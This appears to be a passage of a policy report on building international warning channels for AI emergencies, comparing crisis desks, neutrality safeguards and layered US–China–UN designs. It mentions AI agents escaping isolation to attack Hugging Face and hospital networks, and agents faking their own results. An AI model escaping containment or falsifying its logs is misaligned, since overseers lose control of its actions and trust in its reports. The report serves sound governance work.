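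The IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre has a narrower job. It mainly hears from designated national authorities, so it usually knows the sender. It keeps officers on call at all hours and can bring in specialists from elsewhere in the agency. A host for AI alerts would probably have similar staffing, at least at first, but would know its senders less well.

Relying on national authorities can mean waiting for their reports. The IAEA's public list of events consists of reports from national regulators, along with severity ratings. The list dates a worker's radiation exposure to 9 October 2025, but the British regulator's report on it appeared on 20 July 2026, more than nine months later. Routine health monitoring had revealed the exposure, which may explain part of the delay. The case was minor and the public list isn't the emergency channel, but an international centre can't judge whether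 a report describes an emergency until someone sends it.

### In-house experts, borrowed experts or a relay

The host could employ its own experts, borrow them from national institutes or forward every message without judging it.

Permanent experts would apply the same criteria on every shift and remember earlier cases, so they would be best placed to notice that three small reports had the same cause. But their knowledge would become outdated quickly if they rarely worked with unreleased models. They might dismiss a true report because it described something that models couldn't do a year earlier. An officer who had just raised ten false alarms might also hesitate to raise another.

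Specialists on loan would know the latest models better, if the small national institutes could spare them. Their judgements would be less consistent, so one officer might treat a log as an emergency when another would consider it harmless. They might also be too lenient with a company from their own country or too harsh on a foreign one. For a national reporting system, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes that expert groups be independent of the company that reported the problem, and that technical staff on loan from AI companies step aside when they have a conflict of interest. An international roster would need a similar rule for nationality, which would be hard to follow if the only specialist awake when a report arrived came from the developer's home country.

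Mehta would also have the coordinator look for signs of the same problem at several companies, which a service that only relayed notices couldn't do. Such a service might have forwarded Hugging Face's notice on 16 July, several days before OpenAI identified its own models, and that would have been valuable. But nobody there would have compared the notice with the question OpenAI asked Hugging Face the next day.

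A relay never throws away a real warning, and it is the fastest and cheapest option. However, it would pass on every mistake and forgery, and governments without specialists would get no help in judging them. In the illustration, sending all 1,000 reports to 193 countries would produce 193,000 messages a year to warn of five emergencies.

The best arrangement is probably a small permanent desk with borrowed specialists on call. The desk would check the sender, group related reports and find out who could stop the system, while the specialists judged whether AI was a likely cause. If they had no answer within an hour, the desk would send an "unconfirmed" warning to the members most at risk. This would produce more false alarms than waiting, but searching a log for a suspicious address takes members little effort. Before recommending something as drastic as shutting down a cloud service, the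 host should get a second opinion from someone who has seen the evidence.

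## Would rival states believe an international secretariat's alert?

A government may well ignore an accurate alert that blames one of its own companies or seems to come from a rival. International bodies have faced this problem with disease outbreaks, weapons inspections and nuclear tests, and their experience suggests that rival states accept shared measurements more readily than verdicts. An AI alert should therefore describe what an agent is doing and how to block it, and leave governments to decide who is to blame.

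### Three meanings of "neutral"

An international body can be neutral in its staffing, its procedures or its reputation.

To keep UN staff neutral, Article 100 of the United Nations Charter forbids them to seek or receive instructions from any government, and every member state promises not to try to influence them. Staff also swear an oath not to take such instructions, as UN Today's *The UN must be impartial to the parties but not neutral* explains. A government can break its promise secretly, so the staff's independence also depends on who pays them and who might employ them next.

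Neutral procedures treat all members alike. Under the nuclear test ban treaty (CTBTO, 2023), a state can ask for an inspection of another state's territory. The head of the treaty's organisation must acknowledge the request within two hours, pass it to the accused state within six and tell all the other members within 24. These deadlines would be the same however powerful the accused state was.

A secretariat has a reputation for neutrality when members believe its staff are independent and its procedures are fair. Rules help but can't guarantee that belief. For example, Interpol's constitution bars political cases, but critics still distrust it because some governments abuse its notices.

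### Why a mixed membership is more convincing

In *Coercion Through IOs*, Thompson defines a neutral institution as one whose members have varied and representative preferences. He argues that powerful states seek the Security Council's approval before coercing another country because foreign leaders and publics can learn something about a state's intentions from the approval of such a body. They would learn less from the approval of close allies, who might have agreed anyway.

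Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 50% chance that a danger from a Chinese model is real. They expect the United States to warn them in 90% of cases if the danger is real, but also in 60% of cases if it isn't, because Washington would like to embarrass a competitor. An American warning then raises their estimate only to 60%. If they expect a mixed body to warn in 80% of cases when the danger is real and 10% when it isn't, its warning raises their estimate to 89%.

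The mixed body's advantage disappears if the officials believe Washington controls it. The advantage also shrinks if they start out sceptical. If their initial estimate is 5%, even the mixed body's alert would raise it only to about 30%.

Han and Li (2024), in *Erosion of International Organizations' Legitimacy under Superpower Rivalry*, tested how a rival's presence affects trust. In August 2020 they asked 1,451 Americans to imagine that another country had sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. In the scenario, the judges tied 7–7 and the court's president cast the deciding vote against the United States. Some respondents read that the president was Chinese, others that the president was from Jamaica, Japan, Russia, Uganda or the United Kingdom, and a control group read nothing about nationality. Everyone then rated their agreement with four statements, such as that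 the court is necessary.

Having a Chinese president lowered the court's perceived legitimacy by 7.4 points on a 100-point scale. No other nationality, including Russian, had a significant effect. Han and Li found about the same drop when they repeated the experiment with 659 Americans in April 2021, but no effect among 667 Britons who read that the court had ruled against the United Kingdom. Rivalry between superpowers therefore seems to matter more than general dislike of China.

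The study is a limited guide to alerts. Its first sample was younger and better educated than the American public, and duty officers may react differently from either group. The study also didn't test how Chinese people would react to an American judge. The effect was modest, and people who already strongly supported the court didn't change their minds. But the suspicion has some basis, since earlier research that Han and Li cite found strong evidence that the court's judges favour the states that appoint them.

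Governments' statements about an alert may matter more than the host's. *Legitimacy Politics* (2023) reports an experiment in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States in which statements by member governments and campaign groups influenced people's views of international organisations more than the organisations' own statements did. If the White House dismissed an alert as Chinese propaganda, a press release from the host would probably not restore the alert's credibility. *Communication about Authority and Purpose* finds that information about a body's procedures and performance has more influence than information about its authority and goals. Publishing the results of its drills would therefore help the host more than publishing a mission statement.

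### Wuhan, Baghdad and Douma

The WHO depended on China for most of what it knew about the new coronavirus in early January 2020. On 14 January it tweeted that Chinese investigators had found no clear evidence of spread between people, although one of its own specialists said the same day that limited spread was possible. China confirmed such spread on 20 January. The WHO's emergency committee couldn't agree at its first meeting on whether to call the outbreak an international emergency, and the WHO declared one on 30 January. During these weeks the WHO's leaders praised China's openness in public, while staff complained privately about missing data, according to recordings that the Associated Press later obtained.

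President Trump accused the WHO of deferring to China and gave notice of withdrawal in July 2020. President Biden cancelled the withdrawal, but Trump restarted the process in January 2025, and the United States left a year later. The WHO's rules treat countries alike, and the tweet attributed the finding to the Chinese authorities, but neither protected the WHO's reputation in Washington. An AI alert that repeats a government's or company's claim should therefore state prominently whether the host has checked it. The host should also avoid praising anyone's openness during an emergency.

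UN weapons inspectors in Iraq lost trust because of reports that the US had used their access to spy. The Security Council set up a special commission in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. Many of its inspectors were on loan from governments that still paid them. The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. Weeks later, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's military. The commission's head denied that it had spied for anyone, but Iraq didn't let inspectors back in until November 2002. Iraq had other reasons, including the air strikes, but the reports made its accusation of spying much easier to believe.

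The commission's successor employed its inspectors directly. Its head, the former IAEA chief Hans Blix, accepted tips from intelligence agencies but gave them nothing in return. By March 2003 his teams had found no stockpiles, and France, Germany and Russia wanted the inspections to continue. The better safeguards and the inspectors' findings did not convince the United States, which had already made up its mind. It invaded, and its own search later found no stockpiles either.

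In 2017, World Politics Review's *Why U.N. Fact-Finding Is a Flashpoint in Syria's Civil War* described the controversy over UN investigations there. After an attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets a week before inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons reached the site. In March 2019 the organisation reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon.

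Two former inspectors disputed how the organisation had reached this conclusion, and leaked documents showed that one of them doubted the gas cylinders had fallen from the air. An internal inquiry rejected their criticisms in 2020. In 2023, a separate team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders, killing 43 people. Syria and Russia rejected that finding too. Because the dissent came out through leaks, it looked as though the organisation had something to hide, although the dissent doesn't show that the report was wrong. The test ban treaty handles dissent better by allowing inspectors' differing observations to accompany the official report.

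### A data centre that leaves the verdict to states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna avoids much of this trouble by not saying whether an explosion was nuclear. The treaty isn't in force, but the CTBTO already runs its monitoring system provisionally for 187 signatories, including the United States, China and Russia (CTBTO, 2025).

The system has 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337. They monitor the ground, sea and air for shock waves and sample the atmosphere for radioactivity. The 50 main seismic stations send data continuously to the International Data Centre in Vienna, which can also request data from 120 auxiliary stations. Software turns the signals into lists of events, which analysts review. The centre screens out events that look natural or non-nuclear.

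The treaty gives every member free and equal access to all the data, both raw and processed. A state can have the centre apply that state's own screening rules, or ask the centre's experts to help identify an event. The results of that help are available to everyone. But the member states are responsible for the final judgement on any event.

An explosion at North Korea's nuclear test site at 03:30 UTC on 3 September 2017 put this arrangement to use. According to the CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017), members received the data immediately and the first automatic analysis about an hour later. Better estimates followed within six hours, and a bulletin reviewed by analysts came out on 5 September. By then, 131 seismic stations had contributed, and the centre had raised the magnitude from 5.8 to 6.1. It narrowed the location to an area of 109 square kilometres and described the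 event as consistent with a man-made explosion.

The centre did not classify the explosion as nuclear, because that would have required finding airborne radioactivity that matched the explosion. Samples from a station in Ussuriysk, Russia, went to several of the network's laboratories for checking (Kalinowski, Liu and colleagues, 2018). The CTBTO ultimately found no radioactivity from the test.

Governments didn't need to wait for this result. North Korea had announced the test, and the CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo, condemned it the next day, as the CTBTO's *Remarks by the Executive Secretary at the Resumed Forty-Eighth Session* (2017) records. At the Security Council, a United Nations official cited the CTBTO's estimate of about 6.0 alongside national measurements as high as 6.3. The figures differed, but it was clear to everyone that they described the same large explosion.

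A more recent case was much less clear. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a US official accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. China called the claim groundless. On the day of the accusation, the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, said that its stations had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, according to JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026). Eleven days later he added that they had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart. The CTBTO (2026) said that both were far below about 500 tonnes of TNT, the level at which it can identify a test, so the cause could not be determined from the data alone.

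Outsiders couldn't settle the matter either. The signal was weak and came from a single station, according to Connecticut Public (2026), and the Norwegian institute NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the claim. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* was also inconclusive. Sharing data works best when many stations record the same large event. When the evidence is thin, sharing it spares the secretariat from taking sides but doesn't resolve the dispute. Floyd's two statements are consistent, but it would have been better if the first had mentioned the small events.

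### Safeguards for an American and a Chinese model

Consider­ation of two hypothetical alerts about attacks on hospitals shows the difference, one involving an American model and the other a Chinese model. The American model is running as an agent on its developer's own servers, so naming it identifies the company that can stop it. The Chinese model is one that anyone can download, and unknown people are using it. Naming it helps defenders know what to test, but its developer may have nothing to do with the attack.

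| Safeguard | Alert names the American model | Alert names the Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence and advice, with no verdict on blame | Washington can dispute the cause and still block the addresses | Beijing doesn't have to answer for what strangers did with the model |
| Fixed triggers for sending | Staff can't spare an American company to please a large funder | Staff can't single out a Chinese company to please the same funder |
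| Duty staff from third countries | Americans can't blame a Chinese officer | Chinese officials can't blame an American officer |
| Optional confirmation by both powers | Confirmation by Washington would be convincing | Confirmation by Beijing would be convincing; one by Washington alone would add little |
| A budget reserve | The desk survives if the United States stops paying | The desk survives if China stops paying |
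| Limits on who sees the logs | They protect details of a private model | They mainly protect the victims, since the model is public |

An AI alert needs plain advice alongside the logs, because some governments may be unable to use raw evidence alone. In 2022 about a quarter of the test ban treaty's signatories still lacked a secure account, a national data centre or both, according to the CTBTO (2023). The alert should go to governments before the public. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight’s Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can weaken international rules by showing how common violations are and making them seem more threatening.

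A fixed trigger could be reports of the same agent from two countries, or a developer's admission that an agent has escaped. The host would have to send an alert whenever the trigger was met, but it could also send one earlier. A government might arrange two false reports to force an alert. The test ban treaty allows its council to make a state pay for an abusive inspection request and to suspend its right to make more. An alert service shouldn't block a sender for making a false report, because the next one might be true, but it could label that sender's reports as needing independent corroboration.

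Mixed-nationality teams are hard to arrange. A desk with two officers on duty at a time needs about a dozen staff, and if every shift paired an American with a Chinese officer, those two countries would fill every job. The test ban treaty instead excludes nationals of both the accusing and the accused state from an inspection team. A duty desk could similarly hire from third countries and give the United States and China one liaison officer each, who would see every alert as it went out. The desk would lose some of the people who know frontier models best, but it could still consult them as outside specialists.

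Confirmation by both rival governments would be the most persuasive safeguard because each has reasons to contradict the other. But if an alert required it, either government could block the alert. The host should therefore send the alert immediately, give both governments an hour to reply "confirmed", "can't confirm" or "disputed", and then forward their replies to all members.

The UN scale would reduce dependence on any one donor, but the United States and China would still pay about 42% of the desk's costs between them. If both stopped paying, a reserve equal to one year's budget would cover their share for more than two years.

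Iraq's experience is a reason for the host to employ its duty staff directly. Specialists on loan from national institutes would resemble the first commission's inspectors, so they should see only the records for their case, and the system should log every file they open. Intelligence agencies could send information to the host but should receive only the alerts that go to all members.

Refusing all intelligence from states would be a mistake. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers intelligence sharing critical to verifying arms control, despite the risks to both intelligence agencies and inspectors. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that states often withhold evidence of violations to protect their sources, and that international bodies equipped to handle secrets can reduce this problem. An American agency might tell such a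 host which address an AI agent was using without revealing how it knew, and other members could then search their own records for that address.

### AI evidence that everyone could check

Those records are the most practical shared evidence. If hospitals in Brazil, China and Germany find the same address and the same malicious file, states don't have to trust any single government. Matching logs from three rival or unrelated countries are much harder to fake than one hospital's log, which could plausibly be forged.

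If the Chinese model is downloadable, American and Chinese laboratories could also each test whether it can do what the alert describes. They would learn whether the claim was plausible, but not who launched the attack. A failed test wouldn't rule out the claim, because someone might have modified the model.

Decoy servers would be the closest equivalent to seismic stations. The host could place several hundred around the world, with nothing valuable on them, and send all members the same record of every break-in. The locations would have to stay secret, because a hostile government could otherwise steer its AI agents around the decoys or stage an attack on them. An agent with a specific target might still never connect to a decoy.

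The hardest case is a private model whose developer holds the only full record. Developers could regularly send the host a digital fingerprint of their logs, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, without sharing the logs themselves. If a developer later released a log, American and Chinese specialists could use the fingerprint to check that the log hadn't changed since the developer sent it. The fingerprint couldn't prove that the log was true when the system wrote it, because an agent can fake its own results, as some of OpenAI's agents did.

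## Can several linked channels combine speed with universal membership?

Governments can have both speed and universal membership if they link more than one channel. Rival governments would discuss sensitive details directly, while a central desk would send every country a short warning. This system would need more staff and clearer rules than a single channel, because a message could fail to pass from one channel to the other.

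### Consent and secrecy in a group of 193

Linking every pair in a group of *n* members takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 lines, so a large group needs a central host. But consent and secrecy become harder as the group grows. Suppose, for illustration, that each member independently agrees to an alert 99% of the time and, as assumed earlier, leaks a confidential one 1% of the time. The chance that all members agree is then 0.99ⁿ, and so is the chance that none of them leaks.

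| | 10 members | 193 members |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lines between every pair | 45 | 18,528 |
| Lines to a central host | 10 | 193 |
| Chance that all members agree to an alert | 90% | 14% |
| Chance that no member leaks it | 90% | 14% |

To bring the chance of unanimity among 193 members back up to 90%, each could refuse only about one alert in 1,800.

Governments don't decide independently. Allies often agree, which makes unanimity more likely than the table shows. However, a government whose own company caused the incident would object far more often than 1% of the time, and one objection would be enough to prevent unanimity.

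Even willing governments take time to answer. In the 2024 test of the Budapest network, 56% of the contact points replied within an hour. If ten offices each had an independent 56% chance of replying within an hour, all ten would do so in about one test in 330.

The host should therefore be able to send alerts without anyone's consent, but it shouldn't send sensitive details to everyone. Rivals can discuss those details in private, and Chatham House recommends setting up back-channels between decision-makers before a crisis.

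### Three tiers and the rules that connect them

The table sets out one possible design. It places the central desk at the United Nations for illustration, and the time limits are suggestions.

| | Direct tier | Technical tier | Universal tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States and China, and any other pair of states that wants a line | Specialists on call at the institutes and at least one Chinese laboratory, plus the developer and cloud provider involved | Every state, through a contact point on duty day and night |
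| Content | Internet addresses, times, whether the agent is still running, and whether anyone launched it on purpose | The agent's records and access to the model | What is affected, what to do and how certain the desk is |
| Time limit | One hour after a government learns of the danger | One hour after the specialists receive the records, for a first opinion | One hour after the desk receives a report |
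| Host | None, since each government runs its own end | The institutes, with the UN desk arranging the calls | A UN desk with staff on duty at all hours |
| Rule for passing a message on | The sender gives the desk a short version at the same time, and the other government can't block it | The opinion goes to the desk, which doesn't wait if it is late | Everyone gets the warning within the hour if the danger may spread. Otherwise they get it once the victim has fixed the flaw, or after seven days at the latest |

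Companies would call their home government and the desk at the same time, so the desk wouldn't depend on the direct tier for its information. The desk would assume that a danger may spread unless someone with access to the records can show that it has stopped.

The direct tier also needs regular contact outside emergencies. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing dialogue modelled on the two countries' regular talks about military safety at sea. It would cover notification procedures, shared definitions, routine exchanges of information and a joint review after each incident. Subgroups would include technical officials, industry representatives, and civilian and military cybersecurity specialists.

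Mehta's national scheme offers a useful way to organise the specialists in the technical tier. It has separate groups for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models, each with a plan prepared in advance. An international desk could use the same four groups to decide whom to call. Some of the Chinese specialists may already know some of the others. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites a count by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, of at least 12 unofficial dialogues in which Chinese and Western experts meet.

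Mehta also proposes a measure that could help the desk judge whether a danger may spread. It multiplies a model's training compute by two scores between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model can act and one for how many systems and users it can reach. A powerful but fully isolated model would score almost zero. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated, so a desk that relied on their intended reach would have badly underestimated the danger they posed. Mehta partly deals with this by setting a minimum reach score for very capable models and recalculating whenever their reach changes.

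### The Medicare case under three designs

To compare the designs, start the clock on 12 August, when OpenAI had a written record of the breach. Assume that the company reports it immediately, that Australia has a direct line to Washington, and that each handover takes an hour. Assume also that Services Australia needs four days to confirm and fix the flaw. (In reality it took four days just to confirm it.)

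| Who learns what | Direct channels only | Universal body only | Layered system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US government learns of the breach | Hour 1 | About hour 100 | Hour 1 |
| The UN desk learns of the breach | No desk | Hour 1 | Hour 1 |
| Australia's contact point learns which portal is affected | Hour 2 | Hour 2 | Hour 2 |
| Services Australia and the AI Safety Institute learn the same | Hour 3 | Hour 3 | Hour 3 |
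| Outside specialists see the agent's records | No set time | No set time | Hour 2 |
| Other governments learn what to look for on their own sites | No set time | About hour 100 | About hour 100, with the specialists' advice |

All three designs would have been much faster than what happened. Services Australia opened OpenAI's email on day 30, Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on day 38, and the public found out on day 43. But most of the improvement comes from assuming that OpenAI calls promptly and someone answers, so a single reliable line to Australia would have achieved nearly all of it.

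The layered system adds an outside opinion within hours, which might have revealed the credentials problem before the end of September. None of the designs would have shortened the 54 days between the breach and OpenAI's written record.

### A hospital attack that doubles every hour

The designs differ more when the danger is spreading. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's test and exploits a flaw in software that hospitals use to book scans. When the company detects the escape, at hour 0, the agent is in ten hospital networks, and that number doubles every hour. Some of the hospitals are in China, and hospitals in Ghana will soon be at risk.

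| Who learns what | Direct channels only | Universal body only | Layered system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US government learns that the agent has escaped | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 1 |
| The UN desk learns of the escape | No desk | Hour 1 | Hour 1 |
| China learns which software to disconnect | Hour 2 | Hour 2 | Hour 2 |
| China gets the agent's addresses and the American explanation | Hour 2 | No set time | Hour 2 |
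| Ghana learns which software to disconnect | After hour 8 | Hour 2 | Hour 2 |
| Outside specialists see the agent's records | No set time | No set time | Hour 2 |
| Every government gets the specialists' first advice | No set time | No set time | Hour 4 |

With direct channels only, an American official calls China first, then spends two minutes on each of the other 191 countries. If Ghana is last on the list, it gets the warning about 8 hours and 20 minutes after the escape. By then the agent is in roughly 3,300 networks, up from 40 at hour 2. The official might also decide not to call Ghana at all.

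The universal body warns Ghana in time but doesn't tell China whether the attack is deliberate. Chinese leaders could ask Washington through an embassy, but without an agreed channel they might wait hours for an answer. The layered system is better because China gets an explanation as quickly as Ghana gets a warning, though its first warnings are no faster than the best ones from the other two designs.

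It also works better if a victim notices the attack first. A hospital in Accra could report strange traffic through Ghana's contact point, and the desk could ask the technical tier whose agent was responsible. With only direct channels, Ghana would need to have already set up a line to the responsible country, without knowing in advance which country that would be.

### Where a layered system could fail

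The most likely failure is that one government does not respond in the direct tier. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart during the 2023 balloon incident, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). In Mint's *US and China pursue guardrails to stop AI rivalry*, Rush Doshi, who led the Biden administration's AI talks with China, questions whether China would use an AI hotline.

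The two powers might also talk to each other and tell nobody else. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that their September agreement has no means of enforcement or verification. The remedy is to have companies and victims report to the desk as well, and to compare everyone's message times after the emergency. But officials may be less frank on the direct line if they expect others to learn of the conversation. Limiting the desk's copy to the short warning would reduce that problem but not remove it.

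Conflicting alerts are easier to prevent. For example, China might tell its allies to disconnect all hospital software while the desk recommends disconnecting one program. Every message about an incident should carry the same reference number and a time in UTC, and only the desk should send general advice. Until the desk resolves a contradiction, recipients could follow the more cautious message, as tsunami officials do when they use the earlier of two forecast arrival times. This would lead some hospitals to disconnect safe systems.

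States outside the direct and technical tiers could reasonably feel like second-class members. To reduce this resentment, the desk could give any affected state the details about its own systems and let countries take turns observing the technical group. Both measures increase the risk of a leak. If each recipient had, for illustration, a 1% chance of leaking, expanding the group from ten recipients to twenty would raise the chance of at least one leak from about 10% to 18%.

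More channels also burden small countries. In July 2026, at the first plenary of the UN's Global Mechanism on cyber security, Vanuatu said that the same few officials often have to run all of its channels. It argued that confidence depends on "the certainty of what happens when one is used", according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*. A country like Vanuatu should need to remember only the desk's number, and the desk should involve the other tiers.

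Finally, nobody may take charge of a case. The American office might assume the desk has called Ghana, while the desk assumes the Americans have. One duty officer at the desk should therefore be responsible for each case until it closes, and a handover should count only once the recipient acknowledges it.

Relying on one desk is also risky because an attacker or a power cut could disable it. A backup desk in another city, with one person on duty, would need about six staff. At the earlier illustrative rate of $250,000 each, they would cost about $1.5 million a year, half as much as the main desk.

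### CATALINK and its in-person keys

CATALINK is a proposed crisis line for leaders of nuclear-armed countries. It could provide a technical basis for the direct tier, or a backup if an AI attack disrupts ordinary communications. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, began the project in 2019 to let more than two governments talk at once.

The sender would type a text message on a simple device called the Puck, and a second component, the Broker, would choose the message's route. If the usual networks were down, the Broker could use a worldwide mesh network, in which devices relay messages by radio or other means and route around any that fail. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *New Video Narrated by Rose Gottemoeller Spotlights “CATALINK”* (2025), this should work even if someone cuts undersea cables or the internet fails. A message should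 arrive within minutes.

The manufacturing plan is meant to address distrust between rivals. Each state would build its own devices from a public design, using suppliers it trusts. The code is short enough for users to check every line, and the designers plan to use mathematical proofs to limit errors. They would also invite outsiders to try to break into the system before anyone relied on it. These precautions seem useful for AI emergencies too, since an AI agent that can find flaws in hospital software might also look for them in the crisis line.

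Officials would have to exchange encryption keys in person before two countries could communicate, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK*. The sender would then choose one or more recipients, and nobody else could read the message. This would also help officials detect an impostor, such as someone using an AI-generated voice.

Connecting every pair of the nine states with nuclear weapons would take 36 key exchanges, while connecting every pair of the 193 UN members would take 18,528. CATALINK therefore suits the direct tier much better than the universal one. A central desk could reduce the 18,528 exchanges to 193 by exchanging keys with each country separately, but it could then read every message it passed on.

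CATALINK is still a design with prototype code. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026) says that a global system would need support from most nuclear-armed states, and that the team is still looking for government backers. Switzerland and Germany provide money and political support, but neither has nuclear weapons.

*Strengthening Nuclear Crisis Communications* (Steins 2025) reports that participants at a 2024 workshop in Washington recommended involving Russian and Chinese technical experts and warned that separate networks may fail to connect without common standards. Even if the networks connect, they cannot ensure that a minister answers a call. An AI service would also need a way to send the large logs that specialists have to examine, because text messages can carry addresses and instructions but not logs of that size.

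### Every candidate against the five tests

The table summarises how the candidates stood in December 2026. "Not yet" means that governments could meet the test by making a decision or providing money.

| Candidate | Mandate | Neutrality | Technical capacity | Membership | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute network | Not yet | No, because the United States can restrict access to models | Partly: specialists, but none on a shared rota | No, China is outside | Not yet |
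| OECD | Not yet | Doubtful, since it works by consensus and the United States is its largest funder | Not yet | No, China and Russia are outside | No |
| UN desk | Not yet | Yes, if members can't veto alerts | Not yet; it would borrow specialists | Yes | Not yet |
| New treaty secretariat | Yes, once the treaty is in force | Yes, if members can't veto alerts | Not yet | Depends on who joins | Not yet |
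| US–China incident channel | Partly: agreed, but without published terms | No | Not yet; no staff announced | No, two states | Unproven |
| Interpol | Partly: mainly crime | Doubtful in disputes between members | No | Yes | Partly: always staffed, but unproven within an hour |
| EU AI Office | Partly: it receives reports but has limited power to share them | No, it serves one region | Partly: specialists, but no announced rota | No, 27 states | No |
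| Layered system | Not yet; each tier needs its own agreement | Yes, if the desk needs nobody's approval | Yes, if specialists are on call | Yes | Unproven |

No candidate passes all five tests today. A layered system could, but only if several separate decisions all go the right way.

The table also can't show whether a host would take responsibility for its own messages. The OECD, for example, says in a notice on monitor entries such as *US and China Discuss AI Controls to Prevent Cyberattack Risks* (2026) that nobody should report the contents as its official views. That disclaimer is sensible for a collection of news, but a government that receives an alert needs to know who has checked it and who will answer questions.

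### What governments can do without a treaty

Governments can start on the parts that every design needs without first agreeing on which AI danger is most likely. Mengesha and colleagues tentatively rated joint international action near the top under most of the strategies they compared.

A contact directory is the obvious first step. The UN's directory for cyber incidents grew without a treaty from 92 countries in May 2024 (Digital Watch, *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security*, 2024) to more than 120 by October 2025 (UNIDIR, *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory*, 2025). States could add AI contacts to this directory. They could also link it to regional networks, as the African Group proposed for cyber incidents at the July plenary. The Global Mechanism's working groups are due to meet in December 2026 and could discuss the details.

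The second step is a shared message form. Karson and Koh suggest drawing on the OECD's reporting framework, the AI Incident Database and a classification of harms from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The layered system would also need ratings for urgency and certainty, which the OECD's form lacks, and a box showing which details the desk may forward. Mehta recommends reviewing such a form at least once a year, with a quicker procedure when a new kind of danger appears. At the plenary, Côte d'Ivoire warned that message templates must not slow communication, so a duty officer should be able to send the form with most boxes empty.

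Regular test calls would show whether the contacts work. UNIDIR (2023) found that only a few secretariats running similar networks measure how long replies take. Argentina argued at the plenary that such tests aren't sufficient unless governments also trust the directory enough to use it in a real incident. Asking the contact to reach a technical specialist and report back would be a better test.

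Each country should also name a second contact. If each contact had a 56% chance of answering within an hour, the chance that at least one would answer would be 81%. The improvement would be smaller if both worked in the same building or slept at the same time.

Joint exercises are already common in cyber security. The ITU says its 2026 programme included a drill for national response teams in Dubai in May. The same week, the UN's computing centre ran a simulation of an AI-driven crisis for staff from international organisations (UNICC, 2026). Russia has proposed cyber exercises under UN auspices for developing countries, according to NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). An exercise based on the hospital case could bring these groups together with AI developers. In one round, the American or Chinese desk should refuse to answer, so everyone else can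 practise working without it.
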